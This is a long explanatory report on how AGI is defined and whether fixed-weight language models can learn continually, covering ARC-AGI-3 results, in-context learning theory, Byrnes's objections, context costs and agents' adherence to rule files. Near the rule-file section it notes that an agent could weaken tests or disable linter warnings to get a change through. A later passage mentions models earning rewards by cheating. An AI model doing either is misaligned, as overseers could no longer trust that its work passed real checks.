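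GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage was effectively zero, according to *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the definition. The choice of average decides how much this matters. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth gets

$$\frac{9 \times 100\% + 0\%}{10} = 90\%,$$

but a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give it zero. The post mentions a similar proposal by a critic named Fourati, who wanted an average that reflects how abilities depend on each other. Someone who thinks that learning is essential to general intelligence should prefer an average of this kind, because with the ordinary one a system that can't store anything still gets most of the way.

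*Continual Learning* also argues that better memory would not be enough. A system could write facts to an external store and read them back perfectly without getting better at anything. The post reserves "continual learning" for systems that refine their internal representations and generalise from what they stored. For example, a household robot might remember which plants it watered last week, but to learn in the post's sense, it would also have to work out that the plants by the window dry out faster and apply this to a plant it hasn't seen before. An agent might also do this with notes, by writing down the generalisation and using it, so the difference between storage and learning isn't simply whether a system keeps notes or updates its weights.

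OpenAI's charter takes a third approach and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, learning matters only if the work requires it. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed a similar test in 2005, in which a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks that people do for pay. But he wanted to meet this test with general-purpose systems that could learn or be taught to do any of thousands of jobs. His view is close to Patel's view of office work, because it treats the ability to learn a job as the practical way to become able to do it.

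In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject most of these definitions. They argue that a useful definition must describe something possible, must not contradict itself and must allow measurement. In their view, human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with ordinary chess programs, and people overlook this because they compare him with other people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had replied to an earlier version of this point that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's time, memory and data are limited, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

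Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a better goal: a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. This goal also emphasizes learning, but it sets a much higher standard and leaves "useful" undefined. It doesn't rule out retraining, either. If a company could retrain a model in an hour for each new job, the model might meet this goal, but it would fail the definition at the start of this section.

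Their objection to Legg and Hutter is less convincing. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats all others when performance is averaged equally over every possible problem. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments far more weight. The formula is also a scale with no pass mark, so a system doesn't have to be good at everything to get a meaningful score.

### Four systems under each definition

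The table applies these definitions to a fixed-weight language model that starts each session fresh, the same model with notes it saves and reloads, a version of AlphaZero that keeps training on chess, and a human expert.

| Definition | Fixed-weight model | Same model with notes | AlphaZero | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns new tasks without further pretraining | Only within a session | Yes, if notes count | No, it learns one game | Yes |
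| Goertzel and Pennachin | Partly, within a session | More fully, if its solutions last | No | Yes |
| Chollet | Efficient at some new tasks, but with vast prior knowledge | More efficient where notes save practice | Low, after millions of games | High |
| Legg and Hutter | Has a score that nobody can compute | Higher, if the notes help | Little reward outside chess | Has a score that nobody can compute |
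| Herd | No, mostly working memory | Partly | No | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | "Emerging AGI" for 2023 chatbots | Higher, if notes let it learn skills | Superhuman but narrow | The standard of comparison |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57% for GPT-5 | Higher, if notes count as storage | Close to zero | About 100%, if well educated |
| OpenAI's charter | Not yet | Not yet | No | No, because nobody masters most jobs |
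| Goldfeder and colleagues | No | No | No | No, because the bar is superhuman |

A human expert doesn't meet the last two definitions, since a good programmer can't outperform surgeons, plumbers and tax lawyers at their own jobs. So a system could be as general as a person and still fall far short of OpenAI's standard. It could also meet that standard by having a huge number of skills, while learning less well than a person does.

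Adding notes matters most for the definitions based on learning. In several rows the answer is conditional, and the definitions rarely include a way to decide whether the condition is met.

### ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game

The most direct attempt to measure this kind of learning is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The Foundation defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In its two earlier tests, the player saw a few examples of a pattern and had to give the next answer, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to find things out by acting. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) describes this as the difference between adapting across tasks and adapting within a task.

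Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. For example, one key might slide a block, and touching a certain shape might make another rotate. The player has to discover both by experimenting, guess what finishes the level, and combine the discoveries in later levels. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", so that knowledge from text would help as little as possible. Official scores come from private games, which the designers gave many mechanics that the public games lack.

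Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two testers finished every level. This is why the Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. But OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

For each completed level, the score is roughly

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

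where $a$ is the number of actions the system took and $h$ is the number taken by a middling player among those who completed the level. A system that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25%. One that needs 100 would get 1%, though in practice a run stops at five times the human number, where a completed level is worth 4%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human number.

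The score doesn't count thinking between actions or anything the model learned before the game. In Chollet's terms, it measures experience and relies on the games being unfamiliar to keep prior knowledge from helping. This is a sensible compromise, but a developer could weaken it by training a model on millions of similar games. The Foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

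At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any language model on the private games, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. These results strongly support the definition, because systems that did well at advanced programming couldn't learn a game that members of the public picked up in a few minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that the reasoning of such models, unlike human reasoning, stays tied to areas they already know.

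### From under 1% to 100%

There were early signs that scores depended on the scaffolding as well as the model. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without special scaffolding and 97.1% with scaffolding from a team at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The Foundation concluded that people had put some of the necessary intelligence into the scaffolding, and kept such setups off its official leaderboard.

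In July, OpenAI found a less game-specific cause. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the private games and 13.3% on the public ones. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to reinterpret the game each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, as it does in Codex. The score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

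OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but Chollet accepted the principle. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allows general settings available to every customer but rules out setups that contain knowledge about the benchmark. The Foundation now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the visible notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it can keep its hidden reasoning and compact long histories with the developer's own tools.

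| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the other adapted scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the other standard scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Mowshowitz gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup, but the difference doesn't change the overall pattern.

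In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it wasn't simply trying every button. Its notes from the standard setup show that it invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned next. One note sets out a plan to extend one part to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. This looks like learning by any ordinary standard, and the model did it without changing its weights.

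Measured by cost, however, humans were more efficient. The best adapted run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Whether the model learned "as efficiently as a human" therefore depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or dollars.

### What the scores mean for the definition

In March 2026, one definition of general AI excluded language models because they couldn't learn an unfamiliar game. It no longer excludes the best models. Developers trained better models and let them keep more of their own reasoning, but the models still played with fixed weights. So fixed weights can't be why the March models failed to learn the games.

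The gap between the two setups is also relevant to whether notes count as learning. GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both, but it scored 37 percentage points lower when it could keep only its visible notes. The notes evidently preserved much of what it had learned but left out something it needed, even within a single game. This problem is harder when notes have to last for weeks.

Defenders can point out that each game starts from nothing, so a player never has to remember last month's game or notice that a lesson from one has become false in another. ARC Prize itself says the results aren't proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are far simpler than the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, long-standing critic of language models and co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but expected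 it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks and to do better where a computer can check the answer.

These are fair points, and they matter for software, where a project may last for years and nobody writes down all the rules. But they change the definition. The claim that a system can't learn new tasks has been replaced by the more modest claim that it can't yet show that it learns open-ended tasks and keeps what it learned. Someone could also object that training had made such games familiar to the later models, so they were no longer new tasks. That may be partly right, and the scores alone can't rule it out. But if people made this objection after every success, "new" would just mean "not yet solved", and no system could ever meet the definition.

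## What a model with fixed weights can learn from its context

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games with no change to its weights. This is possible because the context is part of the model's input, and a fixed formula only has to give the same output when the input is the same. For example, the spreadsheet formula for a line of best fit never changes, but it can give a different line for each set of data.

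### Fitting a line inside one layer

Modern language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens. It computes a key, a value and a query for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. To update the current token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. Training fixes the rules for computing keys, values and queries, but the resulting lists depend on the context.

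A simplified version of attention can do the same arithmetic as a step of gradient descent, the procedure that training programs use to adjust weights, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Suppose the context contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict $y$ when $x$ is 3. A training program would look for a weight $w$ that brings $wx$ close to $y$. It measures the error over $N$ examples as

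$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i - y_i)^2$$

and changes the weight in the direction that lowers this error:

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.4, the change is

$$\Delta w = \frac{0.4}{2}\,(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 0.2 \times 10 = 2.$$

The new weight is 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. One step is enough because 0.4 is the ideal learning rate for these two examples.

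Attention can reach the same answer without computing the weight first. It takes a weighted sum of the $y$ values in the context:

$$\underbrace{(0.2 \times 1 \times 3)}_{0.6} \times 2 \;+\; \underbrace{(0.2 \times 2 \times 3)}_{1.2} \times 4 = 6.$$

The 3 is the query, the two $x$ values are the keys and the two $y$ values are the values. The fixed weights hold the general rule (multiply the query by each key, scale by 0.2, and add up the values weighted by the results), and the examples supply everything specific to this line. If the next context contains (1, 5) and (2, 10), the same rule predicts 15, with nothing retained from the first line.

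The example simplifies standard attention by leaving out softmax, the step that converts match scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The shares in the example add up to 1.8, so a standard layer couldn't use them as they are.

Constructing weights by hand only shows that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training would produce them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a simplified layer on a stream of random problems, each with ten inputs and ten examples. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient step. Its weights also agreed almost perfectly with the hand-constructed ones after a correction for scale. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can't do better than one gradient step.

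In ordinary text, $x$ and $y$ would be separate tokens. A two-layer network that received them this way matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer seems to have copied each $y$ next to its $x$, leaving only the second layer to perform the gradient step.

More layers allow more steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step in the example removes a quarter of the remaining error in the weight:

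| Layers, one step each | Weight reached | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 4.58 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 5.66 |

The trained multi-layer networks did better than this, because they also learned to transform the inputs between steps. But the number of layers still limits the number of steps, and a longer context doesn't add layers.

These were small networks fitting simple functions, and they matched gradient descent less closely when they used standard attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their mechanism to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in large models.

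*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers more realistic networks. A transformer layer usually passes the output of attention to a small ordinary network with its own weights. The paper proves that running the two together on a context gives the same output as running them without the context but with a patch added to the small network's weights. With a single weight, for example, a weight of 3 and an input of 2 give an output of 6. If the context raises the input to 4, the output is 12, the same as a weight of 6 would give with the original input.

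*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the proof and finds that the patch to the first set of weights still has rank one, meaning that it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, 2,000 numbers are enough to specify a patch to a million weights. Since context can have the same effect as a change of weights, it is harder to insist that only a change of weights counts as learning. But the equivalence holds for any context, including a useless one, so it doesn't show that the patch is useful.

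### Why more examples may not help

A model can also fail to learn from good examples, however many it gets. Bayesian inference, the standard theory of how to revise beliefs given evidence, explains why. On this account, pretraining gives the model a range of hypotheses about what the task might be, and the context only helps it choose among them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as "amortized" Bayesian inference, because training does the computationally heavy work of learning how to infer, and the model then reuses the result each time. The model only approximates the answer that Bayes' rule would give, without writing down its hypotheses and applying the rule to them.

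Suppose a model's training contained only lines with slopes of 1 and 4. For such a model, the best estimate of the slope is an average of the slopes it knows, in which slope $w$ gets a share proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - wx_j)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random noise in the data. Take $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and the same examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The squared errors add up to 5 for a slope of 1 and 20 for a slope of 4, so the first slope gets about 10 trillion times the share of the second. The model predicts 3 instead of 6, and further examples from the same line only make it more certain.

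By contrast, a model that allows any slope, with slopes near zero more likely at first, estimates the slope as $\sum xy / (\sum x^2 + \sigma^2)$.

| Examples in context | Prediction for 3, knowing only slopes 1 and 4 | Prediction for 3, allowing any slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 5.71 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 5.89 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

So extra context helps only if the right hypothesis, or something close to it, is within the model's range.

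Real transformers can solve a wider range of problems than their training tasks alone would suggest. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on problems with eight inputs and varied the number of different lines (strictly, their eight-dimensional equivalents) in the training data. With up to about 64 lines, the networks behaved like the narrow model in the table and did badly on new problems. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lines, more training on the same set of problems brought the networks closer to the ideal method for problems they had never seen, even though this made them slightly worse at the training problems than they could have been.

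Raventós and colleagues call the new problems "fundamentally new", but all had the same form. The evidence is less encouraging for tasks that differ more from the training data. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, cite three studies from that year that found only limited success on tasks outside the training distribution. They also prove that including more rare and extreme tasks in pretraining makes it easier for the model to identify an unusual task from its context, but makes the model generalise less well when training data are limited.

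For the developer's messaging library, the model's range of hypotheses is probably wide enough that it could identify the right explanation from a few lines of a log. Models can also combine familiar ideas, so they have far more hypotheses available than the number of tasks they trained on. Learning from context is harder when a codebase's central ideas are new and depend on one another.

### Byrnes's argument

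Steven Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, and cites the gradient-descent result as evidence. His 2026 argument is about what happens over millions of updates.

Byrnes's example of "real" continual learning is the deep Q network, which DeepMind introduced in 2013. It learned Atari games by trial and error, changing its weights as it played. It started with random weights and had no expert to copy, and it built later skills on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks human brains learn in broadly this way.

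Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each next move of a deep Q network as the network learns the game *Breakout* over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes grants that it may imitate the moves in its training data, but he says it won't keep improving for another 10 million moves to the point where it plays in ways the Q network never did, even if every move fits in the context window.

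An ideal imitator that could test every possible program would succeed, because it would eventually settle on the deep Q network's own code, and running that code would produce further learning. But a transformer is limited to what its own layers can compute. The teacher improved through a long series of weight changes, each of which depended on the last, and the frozen transformer would have to reproduce that whole series in its temporary calculations. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of steps of a learning algorithm will produce is to run the algorithm, and that a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

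Byrnes also applies this to people. A language model might imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, because its training data contain writing by people at both stages. That doesn't mean it can imitate how Joe changes during that month, or the years someone might spend building a field that isn't in the data.

Byrnes next borrows Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and imagines a country of human geniuses cut off from the world for a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in. He says they would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy, but he doesn't think a group of language models with fixed weights could do this, however long their context windows.

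To explain why, Byrnes imagines putting a textbook of an unknown science into a model's context. He says the model could "absolutely not" criticise the field and build on it. In a more testable version, developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from the training data, then give the finished model several textbooks on the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student can spend a week on each, and her brain changes as she learns. The model's weights don't change while it reads, and for each new token it has only a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of the whole chain of ideas.

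This is much like the narrow model in the table. If no combination of the model's existing concepts comes close to linear algebra, ten more textbooks won't help. But Byrnes hasn't shown that any actual model is this limited. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is a reason not to assume that a model can handle only what its training examples cover.

### Training a network to imitate a learner

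Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, seem to have done what Byrnes says can't work. They recorded ordinary reinforcement learning programs improving from beginner to expert on many small tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the recorded actions improve over time, predicting them well should require learning something about how they improve.

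In one set of tasks, called Dark Room, an agent has to find an invisible goal on a 9 by 9 grid. Each attempt lasts 20 steps, and the agent receives a reward when it reaches the goal. With its weights frozen, the transformer started badly on a new goal and improved over repeated attempts. It needed less experience than the programs it had learned from. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve. Near-perfect learning required a context long enough to hold two to four attempts.

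A harder task had an invisible key and an invisible door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of these and played almost perfectly on the rest.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation. Dark Room has only 81 possible goal locations, and the goal stays in the same place from one attempt to the next. A player can therefore do well by returning to where an earlier attempt ended in a reward, or wandering if none did. The post argues that a transformer could learn this rule without learning anything as general as reinforcement learning. Better evidence would be a network that trained on Dark Room and then learned a different kind of task from its context, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

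One of the DeepMind experiments is stronger evidence of learning from context. The transformer had to choose repeatedly among ten options. The odd-numbered options were usually better in training and the even-numbered ones in the test, but it still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. So it hadn't just memorised which options to prefer, though a rule like "keep choosing whatever has worked" might explain the result.

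None of this meets Byrnes's challenge, because the records ran until the original programs had mastered their tasks. The transformer reached good play faster, but it had seen good play during training, and the original programs finished slightly ahead. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss, then using the friend's strategy to win on the second try. The viewer has learned how to beat the boss but may not have learned how to learn.

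*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* comes closer to a counterexample. It describes networks trained to find their own method of learning a sequence of tasks, with a training objective that rewards good results on both old and new tasks. The networks learned to avoid forgetting earlier tasks as they took in later ones. However, they aren't fixed-weight models, because they are "self-referential" networks, which modify their own weights as they run. They still count against Byrnes's broader claim that training can't discover a continual learning algorithm.

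### Reasoning in text and learning from reward

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Each written token goes back into the first layer, so the model can carry out far more steps than it has layers. In the earlier example, ten layers brought the weight to 1.89. If the network could write "the weight so far is 1.89" and continue from there, another ten layers would bring the weight to 1.99 and the prediction to 5.98.

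Byrnes replies that the model's notes don't help it with new concepts. The textbook already explains matrices, and the notes are just more text for the model to read with the same weights. If it can't understand the textbook, it is unlikely to understand its own notes about it. Likewise, a student who sent her notes back in time to her younger self wouldn't save her younger self much work.

One of his critics answers that notes can be better than a textbook because the model writes them for itself. Reinforcement learning could teach it to try several explanations, identify which ones help and look for an analogy that its early layers can process quickly. The stored keys and values for those notes could then do some of what changed weights do in a person.

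The disagreement is about whether text can record what the model has worked out in a form the model can use later. Text can clearly do this for a number, and probably for the fact that a full queue drops messages. It is less clear whether text can do this for fifty new concepts that make sense only in relation to each other. For that case, the critic's answer relies on abilities that future training might produce, and the critic agrees that current models would fail the linear algebra test.

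The reply about reinforcement learning also exposes a gap in the original argument. Byrnes wrote mainly about systems that learn by imitation, but companies now also train models on whether their attempts succeed. As tasks get longer, a model that can use in the fifth hour what it learned in the first will earn more reward, so training should favour this ability. Byrnes responds with the broader claim that no form of training can teach a fixed-weight model to learn continually in his sense. He gives the same reason, that there is no practical substitute for running the long learning process.

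*Are we in a continual learning overhang?* includes the more moderate view that reinforcement learning would eventually produce continual learning if high rewards required it, but that it is expensive and inefficient, and developers lack open-ended environments where a model can't earn rewards by cheating. That seems right for software. A company can generate thousands of bug fixes with tests, but simulating two years on a project and scoring the decisions made along the way is much harder.

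### Whether "real" learning is the right standard

Several critics object to Byrnes's definition. One asks why an agent isn't learning if it keeps adding new facts to a database and can look them up and act on them whenever they are useful. Byrnes answers with the example of Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who receives a database of 1,000 textbooks and has to design a cheaper laser scanner. When Grog looks up a safety rule about pulsed lasers, he doesn't know what a laser is, or a pulse measured in nanoseconds. He would need years of study before the database was useful to him.

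This is a good reason not to treat storage as understanding. But language models already know about lasers, and about queues, databases and most other things programmers deal with, as Byrnes says. He estimates that reading as much code as these models have would take a person a century of reading day and night, and he thinks someone who had done so could do METR's eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. He doesn't count combining familiar ideas in a new way as learning.

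If he is right, his argument supports step 3 of the case about software but weakens step 2. Fixed-weight models may be unable to do "real" continual learning, but a lot of software work may not need it. The critic who defended chain of thought similarly argues that AI research may be able to make plenty of progress with existing ideas.

Byrnes's argument matters most for unusual private codebases with many interrelated complexities that appear nowhere on the internet. He expects models to do badly there, and says their record so far fits his theory. But models might also do badly because they lack the right files, or because nobody wrote down the reasons for a design. In those cases a person, who can keep learning, would struggle too, at least until she found someone to ask.

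### Experiments that could settle the question

Training a model without linear algebra, then giving it textbooks on the subject, would be a fairly direct test. The model should have to solve problems that go beyond the textbooks, and it should be allowed to write a lot of text as it reasons, since a student might need months. If it failed with both one textbook and twenty, however long it reasoned, Byrnes's view would look much stronger. If it steadily improved as it wrote more notes, his claim about fixed weights would be doubtful. The experiment would be expensive, and filtering the data would be difficult because so much of modern science and computing uses linear algebra.

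The choice of missing field also matters. The model may reach a field that is only a small step from what remains in the data by combining known ideas, but if the gap is too wide, most people would fail too.

A test that needs fewer resources would use algorithm distillation, but end the training records while the original programs were still mediocre. A network that had learned only particular strategies should stop improving at about the same level. If it continued to improve well beyond anything in its records, it would have learned something about how to learn. Researchers should also try the test on a different kind of task, to rule out explanations based on simple rules like the one for Dark Room.

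Tests in invented programming languages can show whether coding agents handle unfamiliar rules, and Continual Learning Bench measures improvement over a series of tasks. Neither fully tests Byrnes's claim unless there are many new concepts and they build on one another.

The nearest thing so far to a country of geniuses in a datacenter is the group of 10,000 AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems that so impressed Patel. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they showed the equations for fluid flow can break down. Nobody can dismiss this as repeating the training data. But the datacenter wasn't sealed. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the staff to a bumblebee, carrying ideas from one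 group of agents to another. The work also took 88 hours in an established field, whereas Byrnes was talking about a century and entirely new fields. The agents did extraordinary work without passing his test, and whether they could pass it remains open.

### How much work fits in a context window

Even if in-context learning is powerful, the agent needs its experience to be in the context. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much computer work fits if screenshots record all of it:

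| Context window | Work history as screenshots |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | Up to half an hour |
| 10 million tokens | About six hours |
| 10 billion tokens | About eight months |

Text takes far less space. Epoch AI suggests that about 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience if text and audio are enough to represent it. A programmer's experience is mostly text, so it should fit more easily than a video editor's. The login repair described earlier added about 12,000 tokens to the standing instructions, so a million-token window could hold roughly 80 such repairs, or eight working days at ten repairs a day.

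Longer context windows quickly require much more computation. In standard attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so processing $n$ tokens takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons. That is 200 million for 20,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, or 2,500 times as many comparisons for 50 times as much text. The computer stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid repeating these comparisons for every new token.

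The cache grows in proportion to the context. An invented but realistic model with 60 layers might store 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. Its cache would need about 246 kilobytes per token, or 246 gigabytes for a million tokens. If the model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, the cache becomes larger than the weights at about 407,000 tokens. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each long conversation needs its own cache.

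In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) conclude from this growth that systems that learn continuously must move information from the context into the weights. They work for Baseten, which hosts AI models for customers. "Must" is too strong if better caches or well-organised notes are good enough, but their reasoning explains the interest in test-time training, which updates a small network as it reads, and Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document into a patch for the weights.

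Having a fact in the context also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Softmax gives every token a share of the attention, so irrelevant tokens can crowd out the one that matters. Suppose one token's match score is 10 points higher than that of each of the other $n$ tokens. Its share is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n},$$

which is 52% among 20,000 others but only 2% among a million. Training can compensate, since raising the lead from 10 to about 14 points would restore the original share. Models also have many attention operations that can look for different things. So accuracy doesn't have to collapse in a long context, but the model has to tell relevant text from irrelevant text more sharply as the context grows.

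Models can also give too much importance to irrelevant text. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, kept bringing up an irrelevant note from the start of its context, whereas Claude ignored it. According to the post, newer models should keep improving at using notes and finding information in dense, long contexts, which should make a "prosaic" form of continual learning quite useful even with fixed weights.

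When the context window fills up, the agent has to discard something. Judging by OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 runs and Lewis's repair tasks, shortening old text seems to work better than dropping it or running out of room, but shortening still loses some details.

Losses build up over repeated compactions. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of surviving ten summaries. Rare events are a particular problem. If a fault shows up once every several weeks, the first occurrence may be gone from the context before the second, leaving the agent no pattern to notice.

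## Prompts, rule files and written skills as a substitute for learning

If an agent can't keep a lesson in its context window, a person can write the lesson down and have the agent load it in every session. Teams already do a lot of this. If written guidance works well enough, a fixed-weight agent might develop software competently without learning from one task to the next.

### What people write for agents

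The system prompt contains instructions that come before the user's request, and the company that makes the agent writes most of it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tracks these built-in instructions across releases of several agents and finds that they change, so an update may alter the instructions that the agent receives alongside a team's own rules.

Coding agents differ in how they load instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. The version of Claude Code tested in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) automatically read the CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder. It read AGENTS.md only if CLAUDE.md imported it, and it read the CLAUDE.md files in subfolders when it worked in those folders.

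A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The agent at first receives only the skill's name and a short description. It reads the instructions if the skill seems relevant and opens the other files as it needs them (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*). *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the median length of a skill's main instructions at about 1,200 tokens. If each skill has instructions of that length and a 50-token description, an agent with 20 skills that opens one of them uses 2,200 tokens, compared with 24,000 if it loaded the instructions for all 20.

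Executable rules are programs, such as tests, type checkers and linters, that check the agent's work. A type checker looks for data of the wrong type, such as text where the program needs a number, without running the program. A linter searches the code for patterns the team has banned.

| Guidance | When it enters the context | Main cost | If the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | With every request | Space in every request | Often nobody notices |
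| Instruction file | At the start of a session, or when work reaches a subfolder | Space, plus the extra steps the agent takes to comply | A reviewer has to notice |
| Skill | Description at the start, the rest when the agent opens it | Little until the agent opens it | The agent works without it |
| Executable rule | Only the output, after the check runs | Time to write, maintain and run the check | The check fails, and the project can refuse the change |

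A project can enforce a rule even when the agent forgets it, by running checks automatically and rejecting any change that fails them. The agent could still weaken the test or turn off the linter warning if it has permission to edit the files that define them.

### How often agents follow written rules

McMillan tested a very simple rule: the instruction file required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, no agent added the comment. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to about 60% to 68% of functions in most conditions. Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference, and neither did adding a second file with a contradictory rule.

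The task mattered more, with compliance at 71% when the agent built a new dashboard and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by about 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% would be at about 64% by the fifteenth function. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline, so the result needs repeating.

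Agents can also comply with a rule only because they would have done the same thing without it. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to account for this by rerunning tasks without the rule, where they could, to see what models do by default. Across 12 models, agents followed 72% to 86% of all the rules, but only 66% to 79% of those that went against their defaults. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because another language model judged most of the results, but all 12 models did worse on rules that went against their defaults. Those rules are the most worth writing, since a team gains little from a rule that the agent would have followed anyway.

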